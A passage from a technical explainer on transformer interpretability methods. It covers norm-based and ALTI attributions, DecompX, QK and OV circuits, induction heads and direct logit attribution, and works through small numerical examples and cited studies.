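The third row gives the stream and the heads equal importance, an assumption taken from attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema's 2020 method. Measured by length, the heads' share is far less than half. The heads' matrices tend to shrink their inputs in the larger models, large weights often fall on short vectors, and the learned gains of the normalisation further increase the stream's share. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other researchers could remove or overwrite many attention patterns with little harm.

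However, the low ratio describes only one layer. If we treat the ratios as shares, which is only approximate because norms aren't additive, each layer of BERT-base preserves about 81% of a position's vector, and all 12 layers together would preserve only 8%. Using a different, gradient-based method, Brunner and colleagues also found strong mixing across layers, although a position's own token usually remained the largest single contributor.

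The split is exact only as a description of what the model computed on a given run. It uses the attention weights and the divisor $s(y)$ from that run, and deleting a token would change both.

### Closeness instead of length

In the small head, John's contribution has the largest norm, but it lies mostly in the third coordinate, so Mary's contribution has more effect on the choice between the names.

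Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the 2021 decomposition but stopped using length as the measure. They had two reasons. The parts of an attention block's output point in many directions, especially in early layers, so equally long parts can do quite different things to the sum. A few coordinates in these models also take on very large values, and a Euclidean norm squares them. Their method, ALTI, measures how near each part $T_{ij}$ lies to the block's output $y_i$, using the sum of absolute differences:

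$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik} \rVert_1\right)} .$$

This deals with cancellation. If a head receives (3, 0, 0), (-3, 0, 0) and Mary's (0.40, 0, 0), the output is (0.40, 0, 0). Both long vectors are too far from the output to count, so Mary gets a share of 100%. The drawback is that both long vectors score zero, even though deleting either one would move the output by 3.

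Applied to the small head alone, without the stream or normalisation, ALTI still puts John first:

| Source | Norm | ALTI share | Effect on the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0.07 | 7% | +0.07 |
| Mary | 0.40 | 41% | +0.40 |
| John | 0.41 | 52% | -0.10 |

John's vector is close to the head's output because the output has a large third coordinate. ALTI accounts for direction relative to the sum, which may not be the direction that matters for the prediction.

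ALTI multiplies the layers' tables of shares to get scores for the whole model, as rollout does with attention weights. The test was to delete the highest-scoring words from a text and record how much the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on SST-2, film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the average fall was 0.30 with ALTI and 0.134 with norms. Both versions used Euclidean length and the same multiplication, so the gain comes from replacing length with closeness. ALTI did better than norms for all three models on all four datasets, though sometimes only slightly. A sentence with missing words is unlike the text the model normally reads, so the size of a fall is less informative than the ranking of the methods. ALTI's scores also have no sign, and the method stops before the classifier that turns the final vector into a prediction.

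*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measures the same thing by intervention. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the direction of the layer's outputs changes. This includes the effect of the MLP, which ALTI leaves out, but it too keeps the layer's attention weights fixed.

### Getting past the MLP

An MLP receives a vector that already mixes information from different tokens, and it can change their proportions. Because its function $g$ is nonlinear, its output can't simply be divided into one part per token. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and -2 to the input of a neuron that passes on positive totals and outputs 0 for negative ones. The neuron outputs 1, but applying $g$ to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

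Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, solved this with integrated gradients, which add up a function's slope along a straight path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual input. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, replaced the function with a straight line through zero and the point where the neuron actually is. For the nonlinear step, the two rules are in fact the same. If token $j$ sends $z_j$ into the neuron, the total is $S$ and $g(0) = 0$, then

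$$z_j \int_0^1 g'(tS)\, dt = z_j\, \frac{g(S)}{S} .$$

The left side is the integrated gradient and the right side is the straight line. In the example, both give the tokens 3 and -2, which sum to the correct 1. But if the second token sends -4, the total is -1, the neuron outputs 0, and both tokens get zero, even though the second token switched the neuron off.

The 2023 study applied this to 11 BERT-type models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, and compared the token-by-token maps before and after each component. It scored the change as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps. Averaged over layers, the scores in BERT-base were 0.21 for MLPs and 0.27 for normalisation, and in GPT-2 they were 0.15 and 0.38. Kobayashi and colleagues found that MLPs strengthen certain combinations, such as the pieces of one word or the words of a fixed expression, and that the residual stream and normalisation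 partly undo this. These maps still consist of norms, so they show how the mixture changes but not how that change affects a prediction.

### From length to score

DecompX takes the further step to the prediction. Multiplying tables of shares, as ALTI does, reduces each part to one number per layer and discards its direction. Modarressi and colleagues instead keep a separate vector for each input token at every position. If $x_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the part of position $j$'s vector that comes from input token $k$, a layer's heads pass on

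$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, W^h_O W^h_V\, x_{j \leftarrow k} .$$

The biases need a separate rule, which divides each bias among the tokens according to how strongly each token's vector aligns with it. After the last layer, the classifier converts each token's vector into a positive or negative amount for each class, and the amounts for a class sum to its score.

The researchers tested this on BERT by masking the highest-ranked words and recording the average fall in the predicted class's probability. On SST-2 the fall was 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.307 for GlobEnc, an earlier method that multiplies norms across layers. DecompX also led on the other three datasets. In an ablation, the researchers dropped the classifier and ranked tokens by the length of their final vectors. Performance fell sharply, by more than when they left out the MLPs or the biases,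 so much of the improvement depends on measuring a vector by its effect on a score rather than by its length.

For models that generate text, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, projected each part of a layer's attention output onto $u_w$, the unembedding row of a candidate word $w$. The part $T^l_{tj}$ that layer $l$ takes from position $j$ adds $u_w \cdot T^l_{tj}$ to the word's logit. Their method, ALTI-Logit, traces these amounts back to the input words with ALTI's shares. In the paper's example, two intermediate positions add 10 and 4 to a logit, and an earlier word makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so the word gets $10 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 6$. This assumes that a word which makes up half of a vector also causes half of its effect on the logit, so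 this step again ignores direction. The method also doesn't trace the MLPs' effects on the logit to any word.

The same paper repeated the German-to-English alignment test. In the best layer, the error rate was 48.6 for weights, 41.4 for norms, 38.8 for distance from the output and 26.0 for projection. The comparison slightly favours projection, because it uses the correct English word and norms are computed without it. On grammatical test sentences, in models up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, projected scores picked out the word that determines the right answer, such as the subject that a verb has to agree with, more often than gradients or deleting words did.

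DecompX arrived at projection by building on norm-based work. It extends the decompositions of the 2021 study and GlobEnc, and doesn't cite the circuits work of Elhage and colleagues. ALTI-Logit is only partly independent of the circuits work, since it explicitly combines those decompositions with Elhage and colleagues' account of components that write to a residual stream.

### The weights stay fixed

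All these decompositions hold the attention weights fixed at their values from the model's actual run. Suppose an earlier component writes something at "Mary" that raises the small head's score for that position by 1. The weights change from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to about (0.52, 0.40, 0.07), and the head now adds 0.86 to the logit of "Mary" instead of 0.47. A decomposition with fixed weights attributes to the earlier component only what the head copies from it, and omits its effect on where the head attends.

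*DePass* (2025) deliberately makes the same choice. It splits the vectors at any layer into parts, which can belong to tokens, heads or single neurons, and sends them through the rest of the model with attention scores and MLP activations frozen. The parts then add up exactly, but they don't predict what would happen if one were removed, because the model would then compute new attention scores.

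A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gives the attention weights some of the credit. LRP passes a logit backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each component. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP with ALTI-Logit. Standard LRP for transformers treats the attention weights as constants. The variant, AttnLRP, divides the credit for each product of weight and value equally between the two factors, then sends the weight's half back to the queries and keys. Of the 0.40 that Mary contributes in the small head, 0.20 would go to the vector and 0.20 to the weight. The equal division is a convention, and the credit no longer adds up exactly once it passes through the softmax. Still, AttnLRP performed better than LRP with fixed weights in an earlier evaluation that the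 paper cites.

Their own comparison uses BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3, a 2024 model family for which they had to adapt ALTI-Logit. There seem to be no tests of these methods on models released in 2025 or 2026, and the alignment and word-removal results above come from much smaller models.

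## How do the QK and OV circuits divide a head's work?

Norm-based analysis entered circuits research through an interactive figure that shows the heads of a two-layer model processing the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. Elhage and colleagues made the figure by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the source token's value vector. They cited Kobayashi and colleagues for the approach, but they measured the vector before applying the output matrix instead of after. The lengths in the figure therefore depend on how scale is divided between $W_V$ and $W_O$, which is arbitrary.

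Without biases, the transformed vector is $f_j = W_O W_V x_j$, the matrix $W_O W_V$ applied to the vector at position $j$. Norm-based analysis runs the model on a text and keeps only the length of each $f_j$. Elhage and colleagues instead studied the matrix itself, which is the same for every text and determines what the head would write for any token, whether or not it appears in the text.

### One equation, two matrices

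The vectors of a text form a table $x$ with one row per position. Two of the head's three steps, multiplying by $W_V$ and by $W_O$, act on each vector separately. Only the other step, averaging with the weights in $A$, mixes positions.

The tensor product $P \otimes Q$ is a compact notation for this: $P$ mixes positions, and $Q$ acts on the vector at each position. An identity, $\mathrm{Id}$, on either side leaves that side alone. Two such operations in a row combine separately on each side, $(P \otimes Q)(R \otimes S) = PR \otimes QS$, so the three steps collapse into one:

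$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\, x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x .$$

For a single position, this is the familiar sum $h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. The new form shows that $A$ determines which positions the head moves information between, and $W_O W_V$ what information it moves.

Queries and keys disappear in the same way. Leaving out the constant divisor, the score is

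$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j .$$

Two matrices describe the whole head. The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, takes two vectors and returns a score. The OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, takes one vector and returns another. The rescaling that changes value norms leaves both products unchanged.

Most of the models in the paper have a 768-dimensional residual stream and 64-dimensional heads. Each QK or OV product is therefore a 768 by 768 matrix of rank at most 64, so a head reads its values from, and writes its output to, subspaces of at most 64 dimensions each. Elhage and colleagues note that running a model with these products would be very inefficient, so they are used only for analysis.

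### Tables from token to token

The two matrices act on residual-stream vectors, which people can't read directly. In the simplest model, we can translate them into tokens. Take a transformer with one layer of attention heads and no MLP. Let $t_j$ be a list with a 1 for the token at position $j$ and zeros for the rest of the vocabulary, and let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, so that $x_j = W_E t_j$. The head's output goes straight to the unembedding, and the logits at position $i$ are

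$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} \alpha^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j .$$

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds a product, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another token. The matching product for the attention scores, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, gives the score between each destination token and each source token.

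If the small head sits in such a model, the relevant parts of its two tables are:

| Source | Score from "to" | Effect on logit of "Mary" | Effect on logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | 1.95 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mary | 0.69 | 2 | 0 |
| John | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each name raises its own logit and doesn't change the other, so this is a copying head. The third coordinate of John's vector doesn't appear because it affects neither logit.

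Elhage and colleagues call the combination of a source, a destination and an output a skip-trigram. The small head implements "Mary … to → Mary". By searching for large entries in the tables of trained one-layer models, they found many others, such as "keep … in → mind" and "Israel … K → nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Most heads devoted much of their capacity to copying, and their QK circuits limited this copying to places where the copied token was a plausible continuation. Some heads had adapted to the tokeniser. At the fragment "R", they attended to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

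The tables also explain a kind of mistake. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay". Its OV circuit raises "mind" and "bay" by 2 each when the head attends to "keep", and its QK circuit gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 from either "in" or "at". The head then adds 1 to both "mind" and "bay" after either word, so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the OV circuit's output depends only on the source, not on which destination attends to it. Elhage and colleagues frequently observed such bugs but didn't measure how much the bugs hurt the model's performance. The direct path or another head may offset some of them, for example by lowering "bay" after every "in".

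The tables are hard to read. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries. An entry may be near zero only because another head already produces the same effect. QK scores can be compared only within one destination, because adding a constant to all of a destination's scores doesn't change the softmax. The QK table also leaves out position, although a few heads in these models attended mainly by position, for example to the previous token.

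The softmax also makes each skip-trigram's effect depend on the other source tokens in the text. If the text contained a fourth source with the same score as START, Mary's weight would drop from 0.20 to 0.12 and its contribution to its own logit from 0.40 to 0.24, even though no entry for Mary had changed. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models. This description is useful for reading the weights, but the model doesn't simply look up each skip-trigram and add the results.

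### What freezing the pattern hides

To justify treating the two circuits separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. Every $\alpha_{ij}$ is then a constant. Everything else in an attention-only model is matrix multiplication (setting aside the division in layer normalisation), so the logits are a linear function of the tokens, however many layers the model has.

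Linearity means each logit splits exactly into one term per source token, like the 0.07 from START and 0.40 from Mary in the small head. The main drawback, as with the norm-based decompositions, is that the analysis holds the attention pattern fixed and so does not explain it.

That limitation turned out to be serious in practice. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) revisits Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model lead to its output and which also freeze the attention patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph for this prompt has a strong direct link from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. The link correctly shows that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", but not why it attended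 there rather than to some other word. On a multiple-choice question whose answer was B, the graph likewise linked the letter B in the question to the answer "B", without showing how the model had picked the right option. Kamath and colleagues write that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts, and they fill it by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

An analysis of the OV circuit alone can therefore fully explain how a prediction follows from given attention patterns but miss how the QK circuit produced those patterns, which may be the step that solved the problem.

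### Testing a head for copying

The OV table $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has billions of entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues used its eigenvalues to try to identify copying heads. If $Mu = \lambda u$ for some combination of tokens $u$ and a positive number $\lambda$, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination. The combination might be all the spellings of one word. Since $u$ usually has both positive and negative entries, it is often more like two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words, with each group raising the logits of its own members and lowering those of the other group.

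The nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix product don't change when its first factor moves to the end. The 50,000 by 50,000 matrix $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ therefore has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which is only 64 by 64, so they are practical to compute.

A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. A usual summary is the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|} ,$$

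which is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive, -1 if all are negative and about 0 for a random matrix. Restricted to the two names, the small head has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and a ratio of 1. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 were significantly copying by this kind of measure, which agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables by hand.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies the ratio to a one-layer model with two heads. It describes the ratio as the fraction of positive eigenvalues, which is misleading because a fraction can't be negative and one head's QK matrix had a ratio of -0.65. One head's OV circuit copied, while the other's had a mixture that a single ratio would hide, with half of its eigenvalues real and positive and the rest complex with negative real parts.

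Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying. A small matrix shows why. Its columns are the source tokens A and B, and its rows are their logits:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 1, the highest possible value. Yet attending to A lowers the logit of A by 1 and raises the logit of B by 3. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, -1) and (2, -3), point in nearly the same direction, so a token has to be written as a large amount of one minus a large amount of the other.

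The diagonal of $M$ avoids this problem, since it gives each token's effect on its own logit. Here it contains -1 and 4, so A fails the test. One can also count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. In the one-layer models, the diagonals leaned strongly positive. This supports the eigenvalue result, but the evidence is only partly independent, because a matrix's eigenvalues sum to the same total as its diagonal, so the ratio and the average diagonal entry can't disagree in sign.

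Deciding what counts as copying is harder. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than individual tokens, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Mapping " Ralph" to "alph" also lies off the diagonal, although most readers would call it copying.

Negative values can also indicate what a head does. Ferrando and colleagues describe a copy suppression head, whose OV circuit lowers the logit of almost any token when the head attends to that token. Elhage and colleagues found heads with large negative eigenvalues in $W_{OV}$ that attend mostly to the current token. They suggest that these heads may erase information from the residual stream, making room for later layers to write.

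### How heads combine

In a two-layer model, a second-layer head receives the embedding plus everything the first layer added to it. The head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves from there.

Two heads joined by V-composition behave like one additional head. If $h_1$ moves something from position $l$ to $j$ and $h_2$ moves it on from $j$ to $i$, the combined effect is

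$$(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes (W^{h_2}_{OV} W^{h_1}_{OV}) ,$$

which has the same form as a single head, with its own pattern and its own OV circuit. Two heads that each attend to the previous token make a "virtual head" that attends two tokens back. There are a great many of these. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

Elhage and colleagues used ablation to measure the combined effect of virtual heads in a two-layer model. They first recorded the attention patterns of a normal run. They then ran the model again with those patterns fixed, saving the heads' outputs but not adding them to the stream. In the next run, they replaced the heads' new outputs with the saved ones, so second-layer heads could contribute only what they had read from the embeddings. Each further run allowed one more step of composition, which showed how much each step reduced the loss.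 The virtual heads made little difference in this model, and second-layer heads reading directly from the embeddings mattered more than first-layer heads.

Since the patterns stay fixed in this experiment, it can't detect Q- or K-composition. For that, Elhage and colleagues compared the weights of each pair of heads. K-composition between an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ gets the score

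$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if $h_1$ writes into the directions from which $h_2$ builds its keys. From it they subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Their diagram had a strikingly simple result: the only significant composition was K-composition between a single first-layer head and several second-layer heads.

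The diagram was wrong. A correction by Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, explains that a software library had moved the first factor of the matrix product to the end to save time. This is harmless for eigenvalues but not for the norm. With

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

the product $PR$ is zero, while $RP$ has norm 1. The faulty calculation happened to measure how far a later head builds its queries from the same directions into which the earlier head had moved information. That responds strongly to one particular kind of composition and filters out the rest. In the corrected diagram, the K-composition with the single head is as important as before, but two of the second-layer heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected no other diagram in the paper.

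### The induction head

The second-layer heads in that diagram are induction heads, which continue earlier patterns by predicting "[B]" after "[A][B] … [A]". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by two properties they show on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

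Take the text "Mary Smith met John Brown, and later Mary", where the head should now predict "Smith". Matching the current token with itself would lead only to the first "Mary", one position too early. A first-layer head solves this by attending from each position to the one before it. At "Smith", it adds information about "Mary" to the residual stream. If it attends fully to the previous token, the stream there contains $x_{\text{Smith}} + W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} x_{\text{Mary}}$. Ignoring what the first layer adds on the query side, the induction head's score for "Smith" from the final "Mary" is

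$$x_{\text{Mary}}^T W_{QK}\, x_{\text{Smith}} + x_{\text{Mary}}^T W_{QK} W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, x_{\text{Mary}} .$$

The second term is the K-composition. It is large if $W_{QK} W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}$ gives high scores to identical tokens, which makes this product the QK counterpart of a copying matrix. Suppose the term is 4 for "Smith" and all other scores are 0. Counting START, the final "Mary" can attend to ten positions, and "Smith" gets a weight of $e^4/(e^4 + 9)$, about 0.86. The head's OV circuit then copies "Smith" into the prediction. If there is no earlier match, such heads attend to the start token and write almost nothing.

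If this account is right, the K-composition matrix, translated into tokens, and the OV table should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, the first because it matches tokens and the second because it copies them. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by a ratio measuring how positive each matrix's eigenvalues are, and all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both ratios are high. They had picked out these heads partly for their strong K-composition, but the strength of a matrix doesn't determine the sign of its eigenvalues, so the test could still have failed. The heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

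An induction head's attention pattern reveals only part of its mechanism. The link from the second "Mary" to "Smith" is a good but incomplete explanation of the prediction. The mechanism also depends on the first "Mary", which gets hardly any weight in the pattern. If we replace that word with "Anna", the match disappears and the weight on "Smith" drops from 0.86 to 0.10. The first-layer head's pattern doesn't reveal this dependence either, since it shows only that the head always attends to the previous token.

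Gradients can also miss the first "Mary". The derivative of a weight with respect to its own score is $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Elhage and colleagues point out that the more confidently an induction head attends to a token, the less a gradient-based method attributes to the token before it.

A different mechanism can produce the same attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second kind of induction head in GPT-2, whose residual stream contains information about each token's position. An earlier head attends from the second "Mary" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one in its query and attends to the token there. This is Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two mechanisms and relates this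 one to a psychological model of how people recall lists. Both kinds of head attend from the second "Mary" to "Smith", so they differ only in their QK circuits and the earlier heads they rely on. Models that keep positional information out of the residual stream, such as those using the common rotary method, can't have the position-based kind.

An experiment by Olsson and colleagues provides causal evidence for the K-composition account. They trained small models in which each key was a learned mixture of the current and previous tokens' keys, so the architecture supplied the information that a previous-token head normally provides. This changed whether and when induction heads formed, and the improvement in the models' ability to use earlier context shifted in time to match.

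### When an attention pattern means what it seems to mean

Elhage and colleagues conclude that in attention-only models, a head's attention pattern can be taken literally when the head acts alone, reading from the embeddings and writing to the logits. The OV table then gives the effect of each source token. This can fail when heads compose. With V-composition, a head that attends strongly to "Smith" may move information that an earlier head brought there from another word. With Q- or K-composition, the attention weight may depend on a word that receives no attention itself. How far we can trust a pattern therefore depends on how much composition the model uses, which has to be measured for each model.

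The rule comes from models with one or two layers and no MLPs, which is a severe limitation. Elhage and colleagues say that MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They expect attention-only methods to explain less than the remaining third, since many heads interact with MLPs. Part of the method still works in a one-layer model with an MLP. If $W_I$ is the MLP's input matrix, $W_I W_{OV} W_E$ gives how much each attended token adds to each neuron's input. The matrix products can't be extended past the MLP's nonlinearity.

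For heads in deeper models, researchers often replace the raw embedding with the output of the first MLP. Ferrando and colleagues call the result the effective OV circuit. They describe successor heads, whose effective OV circuit promotes the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) reports that the substitution gives better results than the raw embedding. It identifies one head in layer 16 that turns an object into its broader category and another that tends to copy. The improvement makes sense because a head in layer 16 never receives a bare embedding. But the head's input also includes the output of the layers in between, which the calculation skips, so the results are better treated as hypotheses about a head than as descriptions of what it does on a given text.

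Composition through MLPs is even harder to analyze. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) studies a model that finds paths through trees. The paper writes out the QK circuit of a second-layer head, with one term for what the first-layer head sends directly and another for what passes through the MLP. The second-layer head resembled an induction head running backwards from the goal. This analysis became intractable for later layers, and the evidence that they work similarly comes from interventions on the model's activations.

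When Olsson and colleagues moved to models of up to 13 billion parameters, they similarly defined induction heads by their behaviour instead of by eigenvalue analysis, which is much more complicated in models with MLPs. They studied 34 models, and in all those with more than one layer, induction heads appeared during the same short phase of training in which the model became much better at using earlier context. They rate the evidence that these heads cause most of that ability as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large models.

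*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies weight analysis to masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. It uses models converted to work without layer normalisation, so that the residual stream splits cleanly into parts. It divides an induction head's attention score into one term for each pair of query-side and key-side components, and passes source tokens through the OV circuit to get a table of logits. Weights and attention patterns alone don't establish which heads the model needs for induction, so the paper also replaces each head's output with its average over texts without repetition.

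## How much does a head's output change the prediction directly?

Direct logit attribution (DLA) starts from the vector a head outputs on a given text, rather than from a bare embedding as the OV tables do. It projects this vector onto a candidate token's unembedding row to get the amount the head adds to that token's logit.

DLA is closely related to the logit lens, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) credits to the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020. The lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the whole residual stream after some middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2 the resulting predictions often make sense well before the last layer, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work,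 different layers may represent the same feature differently, which makes the predictions hard to interpret.

DLA applies the lens's decoding to one component's output instead of the whole residual stream so far. Elhage and colleagues derive the algebra for this in their path expansion, which multiplies out an attention-only model into a sum with one term for each route from a token to the logits. A head's DLA is the sum of the terms for routes on which that head is the last component. In a one-layer model without MLPs, these are all the routes through the head, so DLA gives the head's whole effect on the logits for a given attention pattern.

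### Splitting a logit

Let $r$ be the residual stream after the last layer, at the position where the model makes its prediction, and let $c$ stand for the output of each component that added to it. With the layer normalisation written out as before, the logit of token $w$ is

$$u_w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(r) = \sum_c \frac{\tilde u_w \cdot c}{s(r)} + u_w \cdot \beta .$$

Here $\tilde u_w$ is the token's unembedding row with the fixed parts of the normalisation folded in. It equals the row multiplied entry by entry by the gain $\gamma$, minus the mean of the result. Each term of the sum is one component's DLA, and the terms plus the constant add up exactly to the logit.

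A head's output is itself a sum over source tokens, so its DLA splits further. Source $j$ contributes

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}\; \tilde u_w^T\, W_O W_V x_j}{s(r)} .$$

For a logit difference, the difference between the two tokens' rows replaces $\tilde u_w$. The small head has no normalisation, and its rows for "Mary" and "John" differ by $u = (1, -1, 0)$.

| Source | Weight | Norm | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Difference |
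|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | 0.70 | 0.07 | +0.07 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Mary | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0 | +0.10 | -0.10 |
| Whole head | | | +0.47 | +0.10 | +0.37 |

START has the largest attention weight, John has the largest norm, and Mary raises the logit difference the most. John ranks last by effect on the logit difference because the head copies his name, which works against the right answer. In total, the head multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by $e^{0.37}$, or about 1.45.

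The norm and the logit effect are related by the angle $\theta_j$ between the transformed vector and $u$:

$$\alpha_{ij}\, u \cdot f_j = \alpha_{ij} \lVert f_j \rVert \; \lVert u \rVert \cos\theta_j .$$

Since $u$ has length 1.41, START's contribution of norm 0.07 could change the difference by at most 0.10. John's norm of 0.41 would allow a change of 0.58, but the cosine is only -0.17, so the actual change is about -0.10. This supports using norms to identify heads that write almost nothing, since a very short contribution can only have a small direct effect. Norms are a poor way to rank the other heads, because a long contribution can have a small direct effect too.

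### The frozen scale

DLA takes the shared divisor $s(r)$ from the actual run and treats it as a constant. The divisor doesn't change the ranking of components on one text, but it does affect comparisons between texts. If $s(r)$ were 5, the small head would add 0.074 to the logit difference instead of 0.37. Wang and colleagues skipped the scaling when they projected head outputs in GPT-2 small. They note that their attempts to account for it were complicated and gave similar correlations.

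McGrath and colleagues show that freezing the scale gives DLA a precise causal meaning. In causal inference, the direct effect of a component is the change in the output when that component takes a new value and all the others keep their old ones. If a head's output changes from $a$ to $\tilde a$ and the scale stays fixed, its direct effect on the logit of $w$ is

$$\frac{\tilde u_w \cdot (\tilde a - a)}{s(r)} .$$

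Setting $\tilde a$ to zero gives minus the head's DLA. DLA predicts the effect of removing the head's vector from the final stream while every later component still produces its old output. The total effect is the change when the later components recompute their outputs.

A head directly affects a prediction only through its output at the position where the model makes that prediction. In "Mary Smith met John Brown, and later Mary", the previous-token head's output at "Smith" has no direct effect on the prediction after the final "Mary", even though the induction head depends on it. DLA measures only the last step of a computation, so it can give zero for a head that made this step possible.

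### Why differences are safer than single logits

If a head adds 1 to every logit in the vocabulary, the probabilities don't change, but its DLA for the correct token is 1. Two common adjustments avoid this. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so that DLA measures how much more a head raises a token's logit than the average logit. Wang and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. Over 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, GPT-2 small gives the right name a logit 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 over the wrong name. Its average probability for the right name is only 49%, because many words other than the two names could come next.

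The logit difference also removes effects that the two names share. If a head raises both names' logits by 2 because a name fits next in the sentence, it contributes nothing to the difference. This is useful for studying how the model predicts one name over the other, but it hides the heads that make names more likely in general. The result depends on which wrong answer is used, so a head that matters for "Mary" against "John" may not matter for "Mary" against "the".

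### When later heads erase the write

DLA treats a vector written in an early layer as if it stayed in the stream until the end. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads clear space in the stream, which would break this assumption. Space is scarce because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have about 100 neurons for every dimension.

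Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream that Neel Nanda had trained on web text and Python code. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} .$$

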